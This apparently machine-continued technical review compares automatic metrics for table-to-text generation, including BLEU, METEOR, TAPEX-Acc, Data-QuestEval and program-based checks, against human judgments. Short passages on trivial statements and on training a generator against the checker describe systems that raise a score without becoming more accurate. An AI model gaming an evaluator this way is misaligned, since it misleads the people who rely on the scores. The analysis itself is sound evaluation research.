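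All five metrics scored BART above T5-large with every training set. But people did not find BART's descriptions more accurate overall, and T5-large hallucinated less with every training set. BART's descriptions were longer on average (84, 118 and 98 words across the training sets, compared with 72, 91 and 91 for T5-large), which probably raised its METEOR scores. Length cannot explain the worst error, though, because T5-large's descriptions were longer there.

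The six systems form 15 pairs. Leaving out the pair that tied at 0.39, the metrics agree with human correctness as follows:

| Metric | Right order | Wrong order | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| METEOR | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| BERTScore | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| BLEURT | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Guessing would get about seven right. All four metrics make the same four errors, in which a BART system scores above a T5-large system that produced more correct statements. They do better when comparing T5-large systems with each other, where all four scores rise with the improvement from the small to the medium training set. Some of the differences in the human evaluation are uncertain, such as the one between 0.35 and 0.22, so the counts are only a rough guide.

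### When wording outweighs truth

A controlled experiment helps to explain how a more accurate system can score lower than a less accurate one. In *R2D2*, Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022) replaced a growing share of the reference answers in FeTaQA, the table question answering dataset, with false versions in which one name or other entity was swapped for a wrong one.

| Share of false answers | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore | Share an entailment model accepts |
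|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 99.99 | 100 | 86% |
| 50% | 92.2 | 96.24 | 98.87 | 61% |
| 100% | 84.4 | 92.48 | 97.72 | 36% |

Every metric ranks the sets correctly, because they differ only in their errors. But the all-true set scores just 7.5 points higher than the all-false set on METEOR and 2.3 points higher on BERTScore. On SciGen, with the small training set, BART and T5-large differ by 6 points on METEOR and 3 on BERTScore, although their outputs are almost equally correct.

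Differences in wording or choice of facts can therefore lower a score more than an error in every answer does. The table reasoning system of Kwok and colleagues scored 33 BLEU on FeTaQA, far below the 84 for the set in which every answer is false. However, no real system copies its references this closely, and the experiment covers only one kind of error. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that swapping an entity does not always make a sentence false.

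### A case where METEOR halved

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Distillation of Table-based Reasoning Ability from LLMs*, report a much larger split on SciGen. They used distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. They had GPT-3.5 write reasoning and a description for each training table, then check its own descriptions, and they discarded those it judged wrong. They fine-tuned small models on the remaining 16,858 examples, with the table and the reasoning as input and GPT-3.5's description as the target.

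They measured faithfulness with TAPEX-Acc, the share of descriptions that a table model judges to be supported. Across four small models, it rose from about 55% with ordinary fine-tuning to 82% with distillation, while METEOR fell from 0.15–0.18 to 0.06–0.08. The results for two of the models and for GPT-3.5 were:

| Model | Learned from | TAPEX-Acc | METEOR | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
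| Flan-T5-base | SciGen's medium training set | 56% | 0.16 | 0.84 | −0.82 |
| Flan-T5-base | GPT-3.5's descriptions | 83% | 0.08 | 0.82 | −0.89 |
| Flan-T5-large | SciGen's medium training set | 57% | 0.18 | 0.84 | −0.80 |
| Flan-T5-large | GPT-3.5's descriptions | 83% | 0.06 | 0.83 | −0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 with reasoning | One worked example | 85% | 0.09 | 0.83 | −0.96 |

The Flan-T5 models give the cleanest comparison. For BART and ordinary T5, five of the six sets of reference-based scores exactly match those Moosavi and colleagues published for half of the test set, so Yang and colleagues probably copied them. If Yang and colleagues scored their own models with a different version of METEOR, the copied scores are not strictly comparable with the new ones.

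Shorter outputs could account for the entire fall in METEOR. A short text cannot score high against a 116-word reference, and in the paper's example the distilled model writes a single sentence about one row of the table. T5-large, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, scored 0.17 with descriptions averaging 91 words. If a new model's words matched the reference at the same rate, with the same word-order penalty, its score under the 2005 formulas would depend on length like this:

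| Length of the output | Expected METEOR |
|---|---|
| 91 words | 0.17 |
| 40 words | 0.08 |
| 30 words | 0.06 |
| 15 words | 0.03 |

Outputs of 30 to 40 words would be enough to produce the scores that Yang and colleagues report, without any change in how well the words match. The distilled models may also have chosen different facts, since they learned from GPT-3.5 instead of the papers' authors. The two effects can't be separated using the METEOR scores alone.

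Short outputs probably raised TAPEX-Acc as well, because it marks a whole description as supported or refuted. If each statement has an 80% chance of being true, a one-statement description is fully true 80% of the time, but a five-statement description only 33% of the time. The study is evidence that METEOR and TAPEX-Acc can disagree sharply when systems write different amounts, but it doesn't show that making a system more faithful halves its METEOR score.

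The disagreement is smaller within GPT-3.5's results. Asking the model to reason first raised TAPEX-Acc from 70% to 85%, but METEOR stayed at 0.09, BERTScore fell from 0.85 to 0.83 and BLEURT fell from −0.91 to −0.96.

### Learning to sound like the reference

In the ToTTo study by Merimi and colleagues, the model stayed the same and only the number of worked examples in the prompt changed. These are the scores for LLaDA on 500 tables:

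| Examples in the prompt | BLEU | BERTScore | Entailment by the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0.895 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.913 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 0.917 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.918 | 0.57 |

Giving LLaDA one example almost doubled its BLEU score. A likely reason is that the example showed it what a ToTTo reference looks like, including details missing from the example's input. Merimi and colleagues gave the models only the highlighted cells, so some references contain facts that were not in the input. For instance, one input consists of a year (2016), a film title (*Kids in Love*) and a role (Evelyn), but the reference also names the actress, Alma Jodorowsky. LLaDA named the wrong actress, Maisie Williams.

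Making up a name can raise the score, as the invented band did in the Dahlquist example. Under METEOR's 2005 formulas, a copy of the reference that wrongly names Maisie Williams as the actress scores 0.86, while "Evelyn is a role in the 2016 film Kids in Love", which the cells support, scores 0.64.

The researchers labelled 30 outputs per model by hand, all from prompts with three examples:

| Model | Faithful outputs | Entailment | BLEU | BERTScore |
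|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 47% | 0.62 | 21.8 | 0.918 |
| LLaDA with extra training on ToTTo | 27% | 0.53 | 23.3 | 0.916 |
| GPT-Neo | 0% | 0.31 | 4.0 | 0.834 |
| GPT-2 | 0% | 0.30 | 2.9 | 0.826 |

BLEU ranks the top two models in the wrong order, while BERTScore ranks them correctly by a margin of 0.002. Merimi and colleagues compared the two models example by example and found that neither difference was statistically significant. Both metrics do separate the two LLaDA models from GPT-Neo and GPT-2, which often went completely off topic.

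These labels cannot confirm the fall in LLaDA's entailment score from 0.78 with no examples in the prompt to 0.52 with five. The entailment model also gave GPT-2 a score of 0.52 with no examples, which is hard to trust because the researchers labelled none of their 30 GPT-2 outputs faithful. A fall for LLaDA is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

### When the rankings hold

There is a good case for using reference-based metrics to compare whole systems. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation evaluation* (2019) reports that for translations into English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was above 0.9 for systems but below 0.5 for single passages. Stronger systems tend to be better in both wording and accuracy, so a metric that measures only wording can still rank them correctly.

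LogicNLG provides evidence of this for tables. Chen and colleagues compared 14 systems on BLEU-3, which counts n-grams of up to three words, and on two scores that use the table. SP-Acc translates each sentence into a logical form, a kind of small program, and runs it on the table. NLI-Acc is the share of sentences that an entailment model accepts. Five of the systems were:

| System | Training | BLEU-3 | SP-Acc | NLI-Acc |
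|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pretraining | Standard | 8.4 | 38.9 | 57.3 |
| GPT-2, small | Standard | 12.6 | 42.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-2, medium | Standard | 14.2 | 44.7 | 74.6 |
| GPT-2, medium | Adversarial | 10.8 | 44.1 | 73.0 |
| GPT-2, medium | Reinforcement learning | 10.0 | 45.5 | 73.3 |

Ten of the 14 systems were trained in the standard way, to imitate the references. BLEU-3 and NLI-Acc rank these ten in the same order, apart from one tie in NLI-Acc. BLEU-3 and SP-Acc agree on the order of 43 of the 45 pairs, and the systems in each of the other two pairs differ by 0.1 in SP-Acc.

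BLEU-3 no longer agrees with SP-Acc and NLI-Acc when training targets fidelity. Adversarial training trained the model to avoid sentences with swapped names and numbers, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for sentences that the parser behind SP-Acc classified as true. Both methods lowered BLEU-3 by three to four points. As a result, the medium GPT-2 with reinforcement learning has a lower BLEU-3 than the small one with standard training, although it scores higher on SP-Acc and NLI-Acc.

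BLEU scores were not entirely wrong for these systems. People who read a sample of the outputs found more nonsensical sentences after both kinds of training. Reinforcement learning also raised the score used as its reward by only about one point.

The two table-based scores are not very accurate themselves. On pairs of true and minimally altered sentences, the parser was right 60% of the time and the entailment model 65%. But Chen and colleagues found the same trends across models in their human evaluation, which makes the agreement with BLEU more credible. They did not test METEOR, BERTScore or BLEURT.

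Later systems on LogicNLG have much closer BLEU scores. Zhao, Nan and colleagues (2022), in *REASTAP*, list eight systems, of which these five have the highest BLEU-3:

| System | BLEU-3 | SP-Acc | NLI-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 19.3 | 48.2 | 80.4 |
| BART | 19.2 | 50.1 | 83.7 |
| PLOG | 18.9 | 48.9 | 85.5 |
| REASTAP | 18.9 | 54.8 | 89.2 |
| R2D2 | 18.6 | 50.8 | 85.6 |

REASTAP is BART with additional training on four million generated questions about tables, and R2D2 was trained to detect swapped entities. T5 has the highest BLEU-3 but the lowest score on both table-based measures, SP-Acc and NLI-Acc. Of the nine pairs of systems with different BLEU-3 scores, BLEU-3 and NLI-Acc rank eight in opposite orders. Zhao and colleagues state that higher BLEU does not correlate with better logical fidelity. That is true of these five systems but not of the full list, where all five beat the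 three older systems on BLEU-3, SP-Acc and NLI-Acc.

A similar pattern appears in RotoWire's basketball summaries, where BLEU ranks the most accurate system last. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017) tested eight versions of a neural system, using a model that extracts simple facts from a text and looks them up in the statistics. BLEU and the share of correct facts rank 23 of the 28 pairs of versions in the same order. But a program that filled in fixed sentence templates got 99% of its facts right and had a BLEU score of 6.9, while the best neural version got 71% right and scored 14.5. The template program's low score partly reflects poor selection, since it listed about 50 facts per summary, compared with 13 in the human ones.

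On TaTa, chrF correlates poorly with human ratings of single sentences, but it ranks the largest model above the small ones, as human raters did. However, it misses the benefit of training that model on all the languages together, which raised STATA from 0.28 to between 0.55 and 0.61 and chrF only from 0.39 to about 0.40.

Reference-based metrics are therefore most likely to rank systems correctly by accuracy when the systems were trained on the same references, write similar amounts about the same facts, and differ widely in quality. They are unreliable for judging single descriptions, for ranking systems with close scores, and for comparing a system built for accuracy with one built to imitate the references.

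These metrics are often unreliable for comparing current language models, which usually work from a prompt without training on the references. The length of their output and their choice of facts depend on the instructions. Priyanka and colleagues made this kind of comparison between a trained T5-large and newer, prompted models. Even a clear lead in scores can be misleading, as it was for the BART system on SciGen that got only 10% of its statements right.

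## Accuracy scores from table question answering models

TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc measure the share of a system's descriptions that the models TAPAS and TAPEX, respectively, label as supported by the table. Both models were first built for question answering, but for these scores each model takes a table and a description, with no question, and labels the whole description true or false. Neither score uses a reference, so a description isn't penalized for including a true fact that the reference leaves out.

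### From answering questions to checking statements

Answering questions about a table and checking statements about it require much the same skills. To check "Canada won 3 of the 6 gold medals", a model has to answer two questions, how many gold medals Canada won and how many there were in total. *Table Pre-training* (2022), a survey of table models, describes the two tasks as closely related.

*TAPAS* (2020) introduced a model that answers questions directly from a table, without first translating them into a formal query. Eisenschlos, Krichene and Müller (2020), in *Understanding tables with intermediate pre-training*, turned it into a fact checker that works in three steps:

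1. Join the statement and the table, row by row, into one sequence of tokens.
2. Mark each table token with its row, its column and, for numbers, its rank within the column.
3. Run the sequence through BERT, and let a small classifier convert the result into the probability that the table supports the statement.

The model trained on millions of automatically generated pairs of true and false statements before training on any human-written ones. Some pairs came from swapping names in Wikipedia sentences, and others came from a small grammar that produces comparisons and sums. This training also improved the model's question answering.

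Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *TAPEX*, trained BART to imitate a database. Given a table and a query in the database language SQL, the model had to produce the query's result. They used up to 5 million queries on about 1,500 tables. TAPEX answers questions by writing out the answer, but it checks facts with a yes-or-no classifier.

Both models were trained to check facts on *TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 118,275 statements about 16,573 Wikipedia tables. Crowd workers first wrote true statements, either "simple" ones about a single row or "complex" ones that combine several. Workers then edited true statements into false ones, keeping the length and style and avoiding obvious negations such as "not". A classifier given only the statements, without the tables, was right 50.5% of the time, so the wording alone does not reveal whether a statement is true.

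The models' accuracies on the TabFact test set are:

| Checker | All statements | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableBERT, used for NLI-Acc | 65.1% | 79.1% | 58.2% |
| TAPAS | 81.0% | 92.3% | 75.6% |
| BART, without the SQL training | 80.8% | 90.7% | 76.0% |
| TAPEX | 84.2% | 93.9% | 79.6% |
| REASTAP | 84.7% | 94.1% | 80.1% |

On a smaller set of about 2,000 statements, people were right 92.1% of the time and TAPEX 85.9%. REASTAP, which Zhao and colleagues trained on generated questions about tables, had the best result in their 2022 comparison. Newer models may do better, but TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc still rely on the older checkers.

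BART does almost as well as TAPAS without any training on table questions or queries. Most of TAPEX's ability to check facts therefore seems to come from BART's general language training and from TabFact, with the SQL training adding about three points.

The checkers are least accurate on the statements that make table descriptions hard to verify. A smaller version of TAPAS was right on 71% of TabFact statements involving totals or averages and 72% of those involving comparisons. It repeatedly misclassified a statement that bronze medals made up half of all the medals. Its answers also varied between training runs. Nine runs had a typical accuracy of 79%, but all nine gave the correct answer for only 55.5% of the statements, which is a reason not to rely on a single answer.

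### How the scores are computed

For N descriptions, each with its own table, the formula is:

TAPEX-Acc = (1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if TAPEX labels description i as supported and 0 if it labels it as refuted. TAPAS-Acc is calculated the same way, with TAPAS as the checker. If TAPEX accepts 410 out of 500 descriptions, TAPEX-Acc is 82%. "Acc" refers to the accuracy of the descriptions, while the checker's own accuracy is measured separately on TabFact.

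These scores replaced two that Chen and colleagues introduced with LogicNLG:

- SP-Acc = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[the program for sentence i returns "true" on table i]
- NLI-Acc = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[p(sentence i is supported | table i) > 0.5]

The notation 1[…] means 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The parser behind SP-Acc links names and numbers in the sentence to the table, searches for programs that combine them, and picks the one that seems to fit best. For "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico", the right program subtracts Mexico's gold medals from Canada's and tests whether the result is 1. NLI-Acc uses TableBERT, which takes the table as sentences such as "row one's nation is Canada" and estimates the probability that the statement follows from them.

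The parser correctly classified only 60% of a set of true sentences and minimally altered false ones, and TableBERT 65%. Chen and colleagues concluded that the scores could not reliably measure the share of true sentences, but considered them useful for comparing systems.

A parser can also reach the right verdict with the wrong program. The TabFact researchers examined a similar parser on 100 statements. It linked 58% of them to the table correctly, and its search found the right program for 51% of those. So it had the right program available for only about 30% of the statements, yet 65% of its verdicts were right.

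In *PLoG*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2022) introduced TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc because of these weaknesses. They had found that the parser often produced programs unrelated to the sentence. TableBERT was only 65.1% accurate on TabFact, and they found it "overly positive", meaning that it accepted too many sentences.

### Which score is "overly positive"?

PLoG applies the phrase "overly positive" only to TableBERT, and therefore to NLI-Acc. *LoFT* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) cites PLoG correctly. But *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites PLoG and *LoFT* for the claim that both NLI-Acc and TAPAS-Acc are overly positive. Yang and colleagues repeat the claim about TAPAS-Acc, citing Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, who make it, and PLoG, which does not.

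The PLoG study's results allow a direct check, because three raters also judged 200 sentences from each system. A sentence counted as correct if at least two raters found it fluent and free of factual errors. The results on LogicNLG were:

| System | Correct, according to people | NLI-Acc | TAPAS-Acc | TAPEX-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 40.5% | 80.4% | 56.2% | 52.4% |
| PLoG (T5-base) | 40.0% | 85.5% | 62.3% | 61.7% |
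| BART-large | 49.5% | 85.4% | 67.1% | 63.3% |
| T5-large | 55.0% | 85.9% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| PLoG (T5-large) | 66.0% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| PLoG (BART-large) | 67.5% | 88.9% | 74.4% | 73.7% |

All three scores are higher than the human figure here, by an average of 33 points for NLI-Acc, 14 for TAPAS-Acc and 12 for TAPEX-Acc. The order of TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc reverses on ContLog, a second dataset in the same study that tells the system which cells to describe. TAPAS-Acc is 2.5 to 5.5 points below TAPEX-Acc there for all six systems, and closer to the human figures. On SciGen, the four distilled models of Yang and colleagues also have lower scores on TAPAS-Acc than on TAPEX-Acc. These results give little basis for singling out TAPAS-Acc as the inflated score.

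A metric can score systems too high and still rank them well. TAPEX-Acc puts 13 of the 15 pairs of systems in the table in the same order as people do, and in each of the other two pairs, the systems' human scores differ by at most 1.5 points. Even NLI-Acc matches the human order in 12 pairs.

However, one of TAPEX-Acc's two disagreements with human judges would have misled a developer. PLoG trains a model to write logical programs about tables before training it to write sentences. For T5-base, this extra step raised TAPEX-Acc by nine points but did not raise the share of sentences that people judged correct. With only 200 sentences per system, chance could explain part of the difference.

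### Agreement with people across a wider range of systems

In their 2023 study of language models, Zhao and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of faithfulness on LogicNLG. They report these system-level Pearson correlations, leaving out the GPT-4 systems:

| Score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| SP-Acc | 0.458 |
| NLI-Acc | 0.526 |
| TAPAS-Acc | 0.705 |
| TAPEX-Acc | 0.804 |

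These figures support the switch to the newer checkers, but they rest on only eight systems. The averages published in the same study give different correlations, 0.78 for TAPAS-Acc and 0.71 for TAPEX-Acc, perhaps because the researchers used only the sentences that people had rated. Most of the agreement comes from one weak system based on GPT-2. Without it, the published averages give correlations of 0.25 for TAPAS-Acc and 0.07 for TAPEX-Acc. Adding the three GPT-4 systems to all eight others raises TAPEX-Acc's correlation to 0.86.

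TAPEX-Acc clearly separates very good systems from very bad ones, but this study gives little reason to trust it on systems of middling quality. People rated the other seven systems between 71% and 83% faithful. The systems' TAPEX-Acc scores ranged from 52% to 70% and put them in a largely unrelated order.

SP-Acc fails even when systems differ greatly in faithfulness. It scored GPT-4, prompted without examples, at 43.2% and the GPT-2 system at 43.6%, although people judged 90% of GPT-4's sentences faithful and 54% of the GPT-2 system's.

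Zhao and colleagues suspect that TAPAS and TAPEX are over-fitted to TabFact, meaning that they have learned patterns specific to that dataset. The suspicion is reasonable, because all of TabFact's false statements are edited versions of true ones, whereas a generator can make other kinds of errors. Their evidence is that GPT-4, used as a checker, agreed better with people despite a lower accuracy on TabFact. This evidence is thin, because GPT-4's correlation with human judgments was 0.816, barely above TAPEX-Acc's 0.804.

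### Correcting a score for the checker's errors

If the checker's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the score. Let t be the true share of correct descriptions, a the share of correct descriptions that the checker accepts, and f the share of incorrect ones that it accepts by mistake. The observed score p is then

p = a·t + f·(1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = (p − f) / (a − f)

Suppose TAPEX is right 84% of the time on correct and incorrect descriptions alike. Then a = 0.84, f = 0.16 and t = (p − 0.16)/0.68. TAPEX's errors would pull every score towards 50%. The score would be 16% if no description were correct and 84% if all were.

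But the published 84% is an average over supported and refuted statements, and the error rates for the two could be very different. A straight line fitted to the PLoG study's six pairs of human and TAPEX-Acc figures on LogicNLG gives rough estimates of a = 0.96 and f = 0.30. A checker with these rates would also be right about 83% of the time on a balanced set, but nearly all its errors would come from accepting false statements.

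Applied to three of the TAPEX-Acc scores that Yang and colleagues report for SciGen, the two assumptions give very different results:

| System | Observed TAPEX-Acc | Corrected, with equal error rates | Corrected, with a = 0.96 and f = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, ordinary fine-tuning | 53.8% | 56% | 36% |
| T5-base, distilled from GPT-3.5 | 82.3% | 98% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 with reasoning | 84.99% | 101% | 83% |

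A share of 101% is impossible. The estimate is probably too high because TAPEX's error rates on scientific tables differ from those on TabFact. Chance alone could also explain it, since a score on a test set of 1,038 tables can easily be off by a percentage point. But GPT-3.5 would then have to describe practically every table without a mistake, which is hard to believe because it rejected some of its own descriptions when asked to check them.

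The second set of error rates gives plausible results, but it is no safer to apply elsewhere, because the rates seem to vary between studies even on LogicNLG. TAPEX accepted 61.7% of the sentences from PLoG (T5-base), while people judged 40% correct. If the rated sentences were typical, TAPEX accepted at least 36% of the incorrect ones. In the 2023 study, it accepted only 52.4% of the sentences from one LLaMA 2 system, while people judged 79% faithful. On the same assumption, it rejected at least a third of the faithful ones, so no single correction could fix both scores.

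Some of this variation may come from the human raters. In the 2020 LogicNLG paper, raters judged only slightly over 20% of the best system's sentences correct, with partly correct sentences in a separate category. Raters in the 2023 study judged 54% of the sentences from one of the LogicNLG paper's GPT-2 designs faithful.

To correct a score, evaluators should therefore have people label a few hundred descriptions from the systems and tables in question as correct or incorrect. They can then estimate a from the descriptions labelled correct and f from the others.

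### Long descriptions and scientific tables

TabFact's statements average 14 words, while SciGen's references average 116. TabFact labels a statement refuted if any part of it is false, so a perfect checker that judged each description as a whole would give 0% to a system that gets nine out of ten claims right in every description.

In practice, the checker may not apply the rule to long texts, because its training included none. Human judgements of SciGen descriptions suggest that it does not:

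| Model and training set | Share of statements correct, according to people | Share of descriptions that TAPEX accepts |
|---|---|---|
| BART, medium | 39% | 58.4% |
| BART, large | 22% | 61.4% |
| T5-large, medium | 39% | 54.8% |
| T5-large, large | 35% | 56.3% |

If 22% of the statements in an average description are correct, at most 22% of the descriptions can be entirely correct. TAPEX accepted 61.4%, so it would have to accept at least half of the descriptions that contain an error. TAPEX also scores both models higher with the large training set than with the medium one, while people found the opposite.

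The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the human figures cover only 58 language-processing tables, whereas Yang and colleagues ran TAPEX on the whole test set and may have trained their own copies of the models. Even so, the mismatch is large enough to cast doubt on the level of any TAPEX-Acc score on SciGen.

Splitting descriptions into single statements before checking them would make them more like the checker's training data. It would also show how much of a description is wrong, not just whether it contains an error. A sentence that begins with "it" or "this model" would first have to be rewritten to make sense on its own.

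TabFact also has no label for statements that the table can neither confirm nor refute, because annotators often disagreed about this category and confused it with "refuted". It also excludes vague claims, such as those with "might" or "few". Scientific descriptions contain many statements of both kinds, for example when they explain why a method works or call an improvement slight. The checker still has to label each one supported or refuted, and its accuracy on TabFact does not measure how well it does so.

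Researchers could measure at least part of this problem by testing TAPAS and TAPEX on SEM-TAB-FACTS, which would give error rates for scientific tables, though still for single statements. *SemEval-2021 Task 9* (2021) describes the fact-checking competition that used this dataset. According to *PASTA* (2022), the dataset is small, with about 2,000 tables and 4,000 statements written by people, compared with 16,000 tables and 118,000 statements in TabFact. Yang and colleagues cite only the accuracies on TabFact.

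### True but trivial statements

A system can raise its TAPAS-Acc or TAPEX-Acc score by writing only statements that are easy to get right, because neither metric measures how much of the table the text covers. For example, "Canada won fewer than 100 gold medals" is true, and a similar sentence would be true of almost any sports table. A system that wrote only such sentences would get nearly full marks even from a perfect checker.

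The checker's own errors also favor simple statements. TAPEX correctly classifies 93.9% of TabFact's simple statements and 79.6% of the complex ones. If these figures also hold for true statements alone, a system that only restated single rows without error would score 94%, while one that wrote only correct totals and comparisons would score 80%.

Accuracy scores also don't penalize repetition. The LoFT study gives an example in which R2D2, which was trained to detect swapped entities, wrote five sentences about a table of golfers. Three of the sentences compared Hale Irwin with Gil Morgan, saying that they came from the same country and that Irwin had more wins and higher earnings. All three are true, but the reader learns little from them about the other golfers.

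In that study, raters compared the output of three systems for 50 tables. They judged R2D2 the least varied in its reasoning for 37 tables, and DEVTC, a system designed for variety, for only one. R2D2 still has the higher TAPEX-Acc, 60.2% against DEVTC's 55.6%. That ranking matches human judgments of faithfulness, which also favored R2D2 (71.5% against 63.5%), but TAPEX-Acc doesn't measure variety.

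Language models do something similar. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 tended to write numerical comparisons when prompted without examples, and left out other interesting facts. To address this, Zhao and colleagues made a new version of LogicNLG that specifies the kind of reasoning each sentence must use, such as counting or finding the highest value. This prevents a system from using only the easiest kind, but the system can still choose an uninteresting fact that fits the requirement.

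### Training a generator against the checker

A checker becomes less useful as a measure once developers also use it to improve the system. Suppose half of a generator's sentences are true, and the developers discard every sentence that a checker rejects. If the checker is right 84% of the time on both true and false sentences, it keeps 42 of every 50 true sentences and 8 of every 50 false ones. So 84% of the remaining sentences are true, up from half. But if the developers score those sentences with the same checker, they get 100%, because it has already accepted all of them.

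A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the second checker would accept about 73% of the remaining sentences, and the correction formula would recover the true 84%. The more errors the two checkers share, the closer the score gets to 100%.

LoFT generates logical programs that are true of the table, turns them into sentences, and then uses a classifier trained on TabFact to remove the sentences it labels false. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias NLI-Acc and TAPEX-Acc in LoFT's favour, since both rely on models trained on the same data. Their human evaluation shows no sign of a large bias. LoFT beat R2D2 by 1.6 points on TAPEX-Acc and by 3.5 points in human ratings of faithfulness, though the difference in human ratings is small enough that it could be due to chance.

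Using a checker as a training reward carries a similar risk. In the LogicNLG experiments, training with the parser as a reward raised SP-Acc slightly but lowered NLI-Acc by about one point. If the reward is wrong on 40% of difficult cases, a model can learn to score well on the parser's check without becoming more accurate.

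## Checking descriptions with questions, programs and language-model judges

TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc give one verdict on a whole description, so they can't show a developer which claim is false. Other methods check smaller pieces of the text. Some compare the answers to questions, some run a program for each statement, and some give a language model both the text and the data.

### Comparing answers to questions

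If a description is true, a question about it should get the same answer from the description as from the table. Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021), in *Data-QuestEval*, turned this idea into a metric with three steps:

1. One model reads the table or the candidate and writes questions about it, along with the answers.
2. A second model answers the same questions using only the other source. It can also reply that there is no answer.
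3. The metric measures how similar the two answers to each question are, and averages the results.

For n questions with answers aᵢ from one source and bᵢ from the other, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ sim(aᵢ, bᵢ)

An evaluator can write questions from the candidate text to check whether the table supports its claims, or from the table to check whether the text covers the table's content.

The false candidate "Canada obtained 1 fewer gold medal than Mexico" shows how much depends on the questions:

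| Question | Answer from the candidate | Answer from the table | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country obtained 1 fewer gold medal than Mexico? | Canada | Colombia | Yes |
| Which of Canada and Mexico won more gold medals? | Mexico | Canada | Yes |
| By how many gold medals did Canada and Mexico differ? | 1 | 1 | No |
| How many gold medals did Canada win? | No answer | 3 | No, because the true version with "1 more" gives no answer either |

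The first question works because Colombia won one gold medal and Mexico won two. If answers must match exactly, the candidate scores 0 on the first question alone, 1 on the third alone, and 0.5 on both together.

The answering model also has to compare and subtract numbers to get the right-hand column. If it only looks for a country next to a "1", it could find Colombia by luck, but it would fail on many similar questions. Rebuffel and colleagues acknowledge that the metric is limited by the quality of its question models, and they suggest using TAPAS and other work on table question answering to improve it.

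Most kinds of structured data have no collection of questions and answers for training those models, so Rebuffel and colleagues generated their own. They trained a question-writing model on ordinary text and applied it to the reference descriptions in a data-to-text dataset. They then paired each question and answer with the table behind the description, and trained a second set of models on these pairs. The metric therefore needs references for training, but not for scoring a candidate.

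This is a problem when the references diverge from the tables. For example, the answer to a training question about Michael Dahlquist's band would be "Silkworm", although his infobox doesn't mention the band.

Comparing the answers is difficult too. Rebuffel and colleagues used BERTScore for this, so that "France" in a birthplace cell can match "French" in a sentence. But BERTScore gives partial credit for wrong numbers, so answering "4" instead of "3" may lower the score only slightly. Comparing numerical answers by value would avoid that.

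The researchers tested the metric against human ratings of how correctly a text represents the data:

| Metric | What it compares the candidate with | Correlation on WebNLG | Correlation on WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Reference | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | Reference | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| PARENT | Reference and data | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Question-based metric for plain text | Reference | 0.71 | 0.15 |
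| Data-QuestEval | Data | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Data-QuestEval, trained on restaurant descriptions | Data | 0.72 | 0.16 |

On WebNLG, most of the gain over BERTScore comes from using questions, since the question-based version that uses only the reference already reaches 0.71. Replacing the reference with the data adds only 0.03, probably because people wrote WebNLG's references from the data.

On WikiBio, whose tables are about ten times larger, only Data-QuestEval had a statistically significant correlation, but that correlation, 0.18, is too weak for judging single texts. Neither dataset requires much arithmetic, so these results don't show how well the method would handle the comparison between Canada and Mexico.

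Unlike a single score, the questions show where a text went wrong. In one example, the data gives an astronomer's cause of death but not the place, and a candidate text includes the claim that he died in California. The question "Where did james patson die?" (his name is also garbled in the candidate) can't be answered from the data, so it scores 0.

### Running a program for each statement

A program can do the arithmetic that question answering models often get wrong. SP-Acc uses programs, but its parser often picks the wrong one. Language models can now write the programs instead.

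Eida and colleagues tested this with a procedure called STAT-TO-TEXT:

1. GPT-5.5 generated 100 tables on subjects such as health care and sport, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns.
2. Each of four open models wrote 20 statements about every table, using words such as "all", "most", "no" and "at least one".
3. The same model wrote a Python script with one function per statement. It saw the column names and the statements, but not the cell values.
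4. The script ran on the full table and returned true or false for each statement, with a short explanation.

Eida and colleagues withheld the cell values so that the model would write a general test and not one that fitted the particular numbers.

Each word has an exact definition. If R is the set of rows that a statement is about and S is the set of rows with the stated property, then

most(R, S) is true if |R ∩ S| > ½ |R|

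One statement reads "Most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200 mg/dL". In the table, three of the six patients over 60 have cholesterol above 200. Half is not a majority, so the script correctly returned false, but a reader could easily miss the error.

The researchers then checked the statements for 30 tables per model by hand, 600 statements for each model. The counts in the last two columns follow from their published percentages:

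| Model | Tables completed | True, according to people | Agreement with people | True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 56.3% | 79.7% | 90 of 338 | 32 of 262 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 75.3% | 91.7% | 46 of 452 | 4 of 148 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 | 92.3% | 96.0% | 22 of 554 | 2 of 46 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95 | 96.5% | 97.5% | 14 of 579 | 1 of 21 |

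The 97.5% agreement for GPT-OSS 120B is only one point higher than a checker that accepted everything would have scored, because people judged 96.5% of the model's statements true. The scripts' detection of errors is better evidence that they work, since they caught 20 of the 21 false statements. They also rejected 14 true ones, so about 40% of the statements they flagged were correct.

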